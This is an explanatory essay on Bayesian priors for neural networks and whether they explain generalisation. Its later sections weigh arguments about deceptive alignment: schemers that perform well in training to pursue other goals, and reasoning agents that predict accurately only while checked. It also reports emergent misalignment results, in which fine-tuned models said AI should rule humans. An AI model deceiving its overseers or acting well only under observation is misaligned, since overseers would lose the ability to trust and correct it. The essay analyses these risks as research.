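A prior over programs has a different problem, because some programs get stuck. Suppose the programs that print a sequence $x$ have a total probability of 0.5. Those that go on to print a 0 have 0.3, and those that go on to print a 1 have 0.1. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. A distribution that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure, and it satisfies only

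$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \leq \nu(x).$$

Solomonoff's prior includes programs that get stuck because no computer can produce a complete list of the ones that don't. If one could, we could use the list to write a program that never gets stuck and whose output differs from that of every program on the list, so the list would be incomplete. A computer can, however, list all programs, including those that get stuck. Sterkenburg explains that a mixture of all the corresponding semimeasures belongs to the same class, whereas a mixture of all computable probability distributions is not computable. Solomonoff's approach allows some probability to be lost so that the universal prior belongs to the class it covers.

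The missing probability is hard to interpret. Some researchers read it as the probability that the world ends, but Sterkenburg points out that the sequence was supposed to encode everything, so it could encode that possibility too. We can rescale the predictions to add up to one, but then we can no longer approximate the prior steadily from below.

The leak does little to weaken testing. A semimeasure still gives definite odds between a 0 and a 1 (3 to 1 in the example), and a long run of results can be evidence against those odds. The freedom to choose the programming language weakens testing much more. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers always produces an output, so a prior over its functions doesn't require semimeasures.

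### Limited time to compute

Solomonoff's prior gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that penalises slow programs too. In a simple version of the idea, a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps to print the sequence contributes

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}.$$

A 20-bit program that takes a million steps then counts for about as much as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand.

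This makes the prior computable. We run every program of up to $T$ bits for $T$ steps and ignore the rest. The programs we cut off contribute at most $1/T$ in total, so we can reach any accuracy we want by increasing $T$. This computation is still far too slow to be practical, but the definition no longer depends on knowing which programs will eventually finish.

The guarantee is weaker in return. If a program of $\ell$ bits prints the sequence in $t$ steps, a learner with this prior has a total log loss of at most $\ell + \log_2 t$ bits. For a program that needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the time penalty after a million bits is only about 40 bits. But if the program needs $2^n$ steps, the penalty is $n$ bits, and the bound is no better than the loss from guessing every bit at random. Putnam's argument shows that some weakening of this kind is unavoidable for any computable predictor.

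A speed prior gives more specific predictions than Solomonoff's prior. Once we choose a reference computer, if a learner quickly picked up patterns that require very long computations, that would be evidence that the speed prior doesn't describe it. But the prior matches neural networks only loosely. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same number of steps whichever function it computes, so its architecture imposes a time limit rather than a penalty that grows gradually with computation time.

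Classical probability also doesn't allow for learning through computation alone. The definition of π determines its millionth decimal digit, so anyone who accepts the definition should give "the digit is 7" a probability of exactly 0 or 1, even before calculating it. Describing network training as Bayesian updating raises a similar problem. With a 0-1 likelihood, the posterior changes only when new examples arrive. But Das and colleagues found that with large batches, networks trained with Adam kept improving on validation images with further training on the same data, even after they had fitted 99.5% of the training labels.

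*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a definition for reasoners of this kind. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every statement it considers, and a bet pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit its prices.

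Under this definition, if a sequence of digits looks random to every fast trader, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10 for digits that nobody has had time to calculate. Prices of statements with proofs approach 1, and in the limit all the prices obey the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the definition, but it is far too slow to use.

A logical inductor's prices need not be consistent at any given time. A statement could have a price of 0.6 today while its negation has a price of 0.5. A trader who sells both bets makes a sure profit of 0.1, but the definition rules out only unlimited profits. We could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, so we can't prove from a finite record of a network's answers that it isn't one. Logical induction shows that probabilities for a bounded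 reasoner are possible in principle, but we can't use it to predict what a particular network will do after a particular amount of training.

### More than one prior

Training the same architecture with different optimisers and settings leads to different distributions over functions, so a single prior can't describe the architecture in every case. A modeller can instead use a set of priors, update each one with Bayes' rule and report the range of predictions. For example, with the two coins from earlier, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, the set could include every prior that gives the heads-heavy coin a probability from 0.1 to 0.9. After two heads, the predicted probability of a third is between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the prior. After ten heads, all the priors give a probability of another head very close to 0.80.

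If we try to assume nothing by using too wide a set of priors, we can't learn from experience. Suppose the set contains every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the tails-heavy coin. However many heads we observe, some prior in the set still gives that coin a high posterior probability, so the probability of heads on the next flip still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

Whether results can refute a set also depends on how we use it. In the earlier example of constant odds, $f$ was twice as common as $g$ after training on one dataset, but $g$ became more common after we added data that both functions fit. The set fails if a single unknown member has to explain both results, because each member still implies constant odds. If we can pick a different member for each dataset, a set that includes both odds passes. Only odds outside the set's range, such as 10 to 1, could then refute it.

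### Predictions without a prior

Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker go further in *Martingale Posterior Distributions* (2021), where they start from a rule for making predictions and don't state a prior at all. They reason that we are uncertain about a coin's bias only because we haven't seen the rest of its flips. If we had a long enough record, we could read off the bias. We can therefore express our uncertainty by simulating the missing flips:

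1. Start with the real data and use the rule to predict the next flip.
2. Draw a flip with that probability and add it to the data.
3. Repeat until the record is very long, then calculate the share of heads.
4. Start again from the real data many times, and collect the final shares.

The distribution of these shares is the martingale posterior. If the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model, it equals the ordinary posterior, but other prediction rules can be used too. Suppose we have seen 7 heads in 10 flips, and we always set the probability of heads on the next flip to the share of heads so far. The final shares then have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. No ordinary prior gives this rule from the first flip onwards, because after a single head we would have to predict heads with certainty.

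The rule must satisfy the martingale condition, which language models failed in the tests described earlier. The average of the rule's possible next predictions, weighted by its own probabilities, must equal its current prediction. The rule can still depend on the order of the data. For example, the learner that moves a fifth of the way towards each flip meets the condition. At 0.5, it assigns equal probability to moving to 0.6 and to 0.4, which average to 0.5. This makes martingale posteriors appealing for learners trained by gradient descent, where the order of the data matters and nobody has written down a prior.

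The same learner also shows how permissive the condition is. If we simulate its future flips, $p$ can settle only at 0 or 1, because the next flip would move it from any value in between. After heads and then tails, when $p$ is 0.48, its martingale posterior gives a 48% probability that the coin will land heads practically every time in the long run and a 52% probability that it will land tails practically every time, which is an absurd conclusion from two flips. Rules whose steps shrink quickly enough avoid this, but the choice of steps then determines much of what a prior would otherwise determine. A systematic drift in the learner's own predictions would still refute this description, but bad predictions about real coins would not.

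### What each relaxation gives up

The table sets each classical requirement beside its replacement. The last column gives the observations that could still count against the weaker definition.

| Classical requirement | How networks strain it | Weaker definition | Guarantee lost | What could still refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior comes before the data | Training adapts features to the data | A prior independent only of the examples that test it | An account of how the prior itself was learned | A test error above the bound, beyond the permitted failure rate |
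| Order doesn't matter | Order and step size can change the result | A distribution over training runs | Constant odds across datasets and orders | Nothing, without assumptions about training |
| Probabilities add up to one | They don't, but priors over programs do, because programs can get stuck | A semimeasure | A full set of probabilities for the next observation | Wrong odds, once somebody fixes the computer |
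| Computing time is free | Each network has a limited number of steps | A speed prior | A fixed limit on extra loss for slow patterns | Fast learning of patterns that need very long computations |
| The learner knows every logical consequence | Answers can improve without new data | Logical induction | Consistency at any given time | No finite record |
| There is one prior | Optimisers and settings change the result | A set of priors | A single prediction | Results outside the set's range |
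| Someone states the prior | Nobody wrote one for most networks | A martingale posterior | Indifference to order, and a prior to inspect | Drift in the learner's own predictions |

Relaxations that each leave a description testable can make it untestable when combined. For example, a set with one prior for each training recipe is still testable, because each prior has to work for many datasets. If we also allow a separate prior for each order of the data, and choose the priors after training, the set can reproduce any results. To keep the description testable, researchers have to fix in advance what each prior may depend on, then test it on training runs they didn't use to choose it.

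## Using a prior to explain learned behaviour

Suppose a network trained on red squares and blue circles labels a red circle as a square, and someone explains this by saying that the network's prior favours colour over shape. If that label is the only evidence for the prior, the explanation just restates the result. If the network had labelled the red circle as a circle, the same person could have said that its prior favours shape.

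A prior explains a behaviour only if it meets three criteria. Researchers must have fixed the prior and its likelihood before seeing the behaviour. The prior must rule out some outcomes, or at least make them very improbable. It must also predict the behaviour better than a simpler account does.

Researchers can easily forget to compare a prior with a simpler account of the same behaviour. Suppose a prior measured on untrained networks gives an 85% chance that a trained network will rely on colour, and 90 of 100 newly trained networks then do. The prior's log loss is 48 bits, compared with 100 bits for a coin flip. But if 88 of an earlier 100 trained networks relied on colour, simply predicting 88% gives a loss of 47 bits. The prior is useful only for tasks where no such record exists.

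Mingard and colleagues' predictions for Boolean functions come close to meeting all three criteria. The researchers measured the prior on untrained networks, and it correctly predicted how the complexity of the learned function would change with the scale of the weights. An effective prior fitted to a single training set doesn't meet the criteria, because it could have been fitted to any result.

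A reader of Quintin Pope's roundup of papers on inductive bias made a similar complaint about one paper's explanation of why networks generalise better when their weights lie in a flat region of the loss. The explanation is that the training and test losses have nearby minima, so if the region is flat, the test loss is still low at the training minimum. The reader objected that this restates the question, because it doesn't explain why the two minima are close together. Pope finds the explanation fairly intuitive.

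### From simple functions to good generalisation

Many researchers think networks generalise because training tends to produce simple functions, and they often call this a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this explanation seems well supported because of older theorems, but that those theorems are about something else.

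The older theorems limit the gap between training error and test error for a class of models with limited capacity, which roughly means that the class can't fit arbitrary labels. With enough independent examples, the gap is small for every model in the class at once. A small class gets this guarantee even if all its functions are complicated. The class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ doesn't, because it has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number.

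Neural networks don't have limited capacity in this sense. Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave the training images in a standard dataset random labels, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. Noisy labels cause a further problem, because if even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and expected test error, however much data it gets.

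The newer explanation therefore concerns individual models. Among the models that fit the data perfectly, training tends to produce certain ones, such as those with small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers call these models simple and conclude that they should generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this conclusion, and they point out that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. They criticise work by Mingard and colleagues and by Goldblum and colleagues on these grounds.

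They discuss three ways to fill the gap and endorse none of them:

- The world itself might be simple. This is a very strong assumption, and the success of machine learning can't be the evidence for it if the assumption is supposed to explain that success.
- The data might be simple because people collect and organise them in ways that leave simple patterns in them.
- Simplicity might help only in some domains. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that natural images have a particular statistical structure that deep networks exploit, and Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the bias of ReLU networks suits images but not tables.

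A better reply drops the word "simple" and asks how probable the target is under the prior. Pakman and colleagues summarise an argument of this kind from work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose a learner draws random weights until the network fits the training data, and each draw gives the target function with probability $p$. The target always fits, so the learner needs at most $1/p$ draws on average. In effect it has chosen from a list of about $1/p$ functions, which it drew without looking at the data, and the older theorems apply to a list of that size. With $m$ examples, the error is, with 95% confidence, at most roughly

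$$\frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln 20}{m}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 examples limit the error to about 1.7%. If $p$ is $2^{-1000}$, the limit is 70%, which is useless.

This theorem holds for individual functions, whatever they look like, but it still needs the assumption that the target has a high probability under the network's prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds, which are tight only if the models that fit real data also compress well. The gap remains, but an explicit prior turns it into a number that researchers can sometimes estimate for a particular network and task.

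On the Bayesian view that Sterkenburg describes, any such justification is relative to a prior, and an explicit prior at least shows what the assumptions are. This is an advantage over appealing to Occam's razor, but it doesn't explain why the assumptions hold. The theorem also covers random sampling rather than gradient descent.

### Whether volume explains anything

Pakman and colleagues make a related complaint about the volume hypothesis. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, partly because good generalisation depends on the test data. Even with the test data fixed, it is nearly circular to explain why networks that fit the training data usually do well on new data by saying that most of the weights that fit the training data do well on new data.

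The best evidence that the volume hypothesis isn't a tautology is that it has failed several tests. On small training sets, gradient descent found much better solutions than random sampling did, and the density-of-states results showed the same for binary networks. Once researchers fix the distribution over weights, the training data and the test data, the hypothesis rules out some outcomes, so it makes a prediction about trained networks, even if it is a shallow explanation of them.

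Pakman and colleagues prefer simplicity bias as an explanation, and they consider it well defined because random weights determine a probability for every function. But those probabilities would be well defined even if the probable functions were complex. Calling the functions simple requires a measure of complexity, and the choice of measure raises the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues again. The measured distribution over functions is therefore a better starting point than either volume or simplicity.

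### Biases that come from the data

Pope doubts that the architecture alone determines a network's biases. He expects many of them to come from complicated interactions between architecture, training process and data. One paper in his roundup changes the loss function to control how strongly a network is biased towards slowly varying functions. In another, researchers removed this bias entirely, and the networks still worked well on some tasks, occasionally better than before. This result counts against the view that the bias explains why networks generalise.

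He also describes an experiment in which a description-length prior would make the wrong prediction. The data contained a simple feature that classified most examples correctly and a slightly more complex one that classified all of them correctly. The network learned the simple feature and memorised the exceptions. Pope continued training for 2.5 million steps, and the network never switched to the more complex feature.

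Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two classes, the simple feature gets 100 of them wrong, and the better feature takes 50 more bits to describe. Identifying the 100 exceptions takes about 800 bits, so the better feature gives a total description that is 750 bits shorter. A prior based on description length therefore makes it practically impossible that the network would learn the simple feature, as it was observed to do. Saying that the network is biased toward simplicity "in its own sense" would only rename the result.

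One can answer Pope by measuring the prior after pretraining. If pretraining changes a network's biases, a prior measured on the pretrained network will include those changes, and researchers can use it to predict what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) will do. The prior is still fixed before the network learns the behaviour it is used to explain. However, it can't explain where the biases learned in pretraining came from, and researchers would have to measure it again for every pretrained model.

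### Counting possible goals

Some AI safety arguments about deceptive alignment, also called scheming, rely on priors that nobody has measured. A scheming model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. It could give the same answers as an honest model on all the training data. A 0-1 likelihood then leaves the odds between the two unchanged, so the prior determines the conclusion.

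Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a counting argument for expecting it. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, because most goals give it a reason to do well in training. So there are more possible schemers than honest models. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

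The number of possibilities settles the question only if they have similar probabilities. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{schemers}} P(f)}{\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{honest}} P(f)}.$$

Suppose there are a million schemers for every honest model, and the prior halves with each additional bit of complexity. If each schemer is 10 bits more complex than the honest model, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. If each is 30 bits more complex, they are about 1,000 to 1 against. Twenty bits is a tiny amount of information in a network with billions of weights, and nobody can estimate the difference in complexity that precisely.

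Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. This is a decisive objection to a uniform prior over functions. The measurements on untrained networks also support it, since they show that the prior probabilities of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude.

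Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict argument either. He gives some weight to a looser version, in which schemers are so numerous that we should take them seriously unless we have a specific reason not to. Belrose and Pope answer that an equally loose argument would predict overfitting.

Defenders of counting can count weight settings instead of functions. This fits the evidence on generalisation much better, because functions that generalise often occupy a large share of weight space. But the argument then depends on how much of weight space schemers and honest models occupy, which none of the measurements described so far cover.

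They can also point out that an overfitted network fails on held-out test data, whereas a schemer would pass. Good test scores show that the prior isn't flat, but not which of two models it favours when both score well. So Belrose and Pope remove one reason to expect scheming, but their comparison with overfitting doesn't show that scheming is improbable.

### Simplicity and deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives a more detailed argument in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He says researchers don't understand inductive biases very well, so he considers two scenarios, one with high path dependence and one with low.

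In the low path dependence case, Hubinger assumes that training finds the simplest model that performs well, and compares three kinds of such model. One has the whole training objective built into its goals. Another has a pointer to the place where its knowledge of the world describes that objective. The third, the deceptive model, has some unrelated long-term goal and works out that it should do well in training to achieve it. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason to do well, including very simple goals, so Hubinger expects a preference for simplicity to favour the deceptive model. A preference for fast computation would count against it, because it has to work out its strategy each time, but he doubts that developers could make that preference strong enough without losing performance.

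If training is highly path-dependent and the model picks up a rough goal before it learns about its own training, gradient descent might make that goal long-term more easily than it would build an accurate pointer to the training objective. Hubinger therefore expects deception in this scenario too.

Critics of the simplicity argument reply that a deceptive model also has to know the training objective in detail, and needs a pointer to that knowledge when deciding how to act. Both models then contain the pointer, so the difference in complexity between them could shrink or disappear.

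The argument depends on a prior over goals, based on how a network would store them. The available measurements use Lempel-Ziv complexity for short strings of labels, or the frequencies of functions. Pope explains why it is hard to derive a prior over goals from these. The tangent kernel gives a list of functions and how easily a network can learn each one. Ranking the functions by frequency is straightforward, but nobody knows how to rank them by how much they would make a network like geese, let alone deceive people. He suggests studying the kernels of pretrained language models, whose training may have made meaningful behaviours easier to learn. At the time, he had found no paper that attempted this.

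Hubinger's analysis is a forecast from assumed priors by the three criteria. Both scenarios lead to deception, so observing deception wouldn't show which prior was right. Working through two scenarios is sensible when the right prior is unknown. The conclusion could still be true, but the measurements described in earlier sections give it very little support.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a free-energy formula that makes a similar worry testable. For example, developers might specify good behaviour in thousands of pages of rules and examples, and a model might learn a much simpler shortcut that complies with most of them. To test this, researchers would need the losses and learning coefficients of an aligned and a misaligned solution, but the paper gives no measured values for either solution.

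### Priors that find better priors

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a different danger in broad priors such as Solomonoff's, which give some probability to every program that makes predictions. Some of those programs contain priors of their own, which may be better than the original.

He illustrates this with a badly designed programming language in which every character must appear ten times. Suppose a good explanation of the data takes 1,000 bits in a sensible language and 10,000 in this one. An interpreter for the sensible language takes 100 bits, or 1,000 with the repetition. A program that begins with the interpreter and then gives the explanation in the sensible language is therefore 2,000 bits long. This indirect version has a prior probability of $2^{-2000}$, compared with $2^{-10000}$ for the direct one, so it gets almost all the posterior.

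Christiano expects something similar to happen with reasoning agents. A random program is a poor guess about the world, and an agent with time to think could do better. For example, it could ignore worlds in which nobody exists to make predictions. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the posterior will favour programs that contain the agent. The agent might have goals of its own and predict accurately only while someone can check its predictions. Even if it isn't deceptive, its methods might work badly on questions that people care about but can't easily check.

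He therefore proposes giving the system a better prior from the start. In one version, people judge how plausible some written background assumptions $Z$ are, and how likely each training example would be if $Z$ were true. Neural networks learn to imitate these judgements, and the system looks for the $Z$ that maximises

$$\log P(Z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

It then uses this $Z$ to answer new questions. A set of assumptions short enough for a person to read would probably limit the system to human performance, so the proposal also needs a way for people to evaluate much longer sets.

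Christiano's argument applies to a real network only if an agent with a better prior has a short description under the network's own prior, and if training can find that agent. Prior-data fitted networks show that a transformer can learn to apply a prior different from that of its random weights. But their developers trained them to do this, and the results give no sign that the networks have goals. The step from programs to networks also resembles Bushnaq's unproven conjecture that some architectures do about as well as a prior over programs. Christiano says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. The possibility is worth checking, but the argument doesn't yet explain any behaviour observed in a trained network.

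### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In one case, researchers have both observed a surprising generalisation and measured the competing solutions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers containing security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

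*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Experts surveyed before the original result was public had not expected that result.

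A model could fit the medical data by giving bad medical advice and behaving normally otherwise, so why does fine-tuning find the broad solution? Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad one. They got the narrow one by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' answers on other subjects, which shows that the model can learn the narrow solution.

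They then compared how well the solutions fitted the bad medical advice when their weight changes had the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The broad solution reached a lower loss, so it needed a smaller change to fit equally well. It was also more stable, since its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to the weights. It had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made this direction of change important.

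A Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights would favour the smaller change. If the broad and narrow solutions fit equally well and have norms $r_B$ and $r_N$, the log odds from the prior density are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})} = \frac{r_N^2 - r_B^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the norms are 5 and 6. With $\sigma = 1$, the odds are about 245 to 1 for the broad solution. With $\sigma = 3$, they are less than 2 to 1, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ they are more than 3 billion to 1. The measured norms show which solution this prior favours but not how strongly, because that depends on $\sigma$, which the norms don't determine.

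Stability affects the volume around each solution. If 1,000 weights can vary and the loss has 1% less curvature in every direction around the broad solution, the volume of nearly equally good weights is about 152 times larger there than around the narrow one. A prior would let researchers add the effects of norm and stability on one scale. They could then predict, for example, how strong the KL penalty must be before training switches to the narrow solution. Without such a prediction, saying that the prior favours the broad solution summarises the measurements but adds no further explanation.

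A prior over the kinds of assistant that a model can imitate might add more. Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The answers contained the same code, but the fine-tuned model showed almost no broad misalignment. Norm and stability don't explain this difference unless someone measures them again for the control, but Bayes' rule can. Suppose a helpful assistant adds an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, the other two assistants in the table always do, and all three comply when the user asks for one. With invented priors, five examples give:

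| Assistant | Prior | After five unrequested holes | After five requested holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | Almost 0 | 98.9% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Helpful except when writing code | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |

Unrequested holes rule out the helpful assistant, and the prior then decides between the other two. All three are equally likely to produce requested holes, so those don't change the probabilities. This account explains both results with one set of probabilities, and broad misalignment in the control would have counted strongly against it.

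However, the numbers in the table were set after the experiment, so they don't meet the requirement to set the prior in advance. Researchers could meet it by estimating, before any fine-tuning, how readily the pretrained model produces text from a generally malicious assistant compared with text from one that misbehaves on a single subject. They could then use these estimates to predict the rate of broad misalignment for a new set of harmful datasets, and compare the predictions with a simple baseline, the average rate for the earlier datasets.
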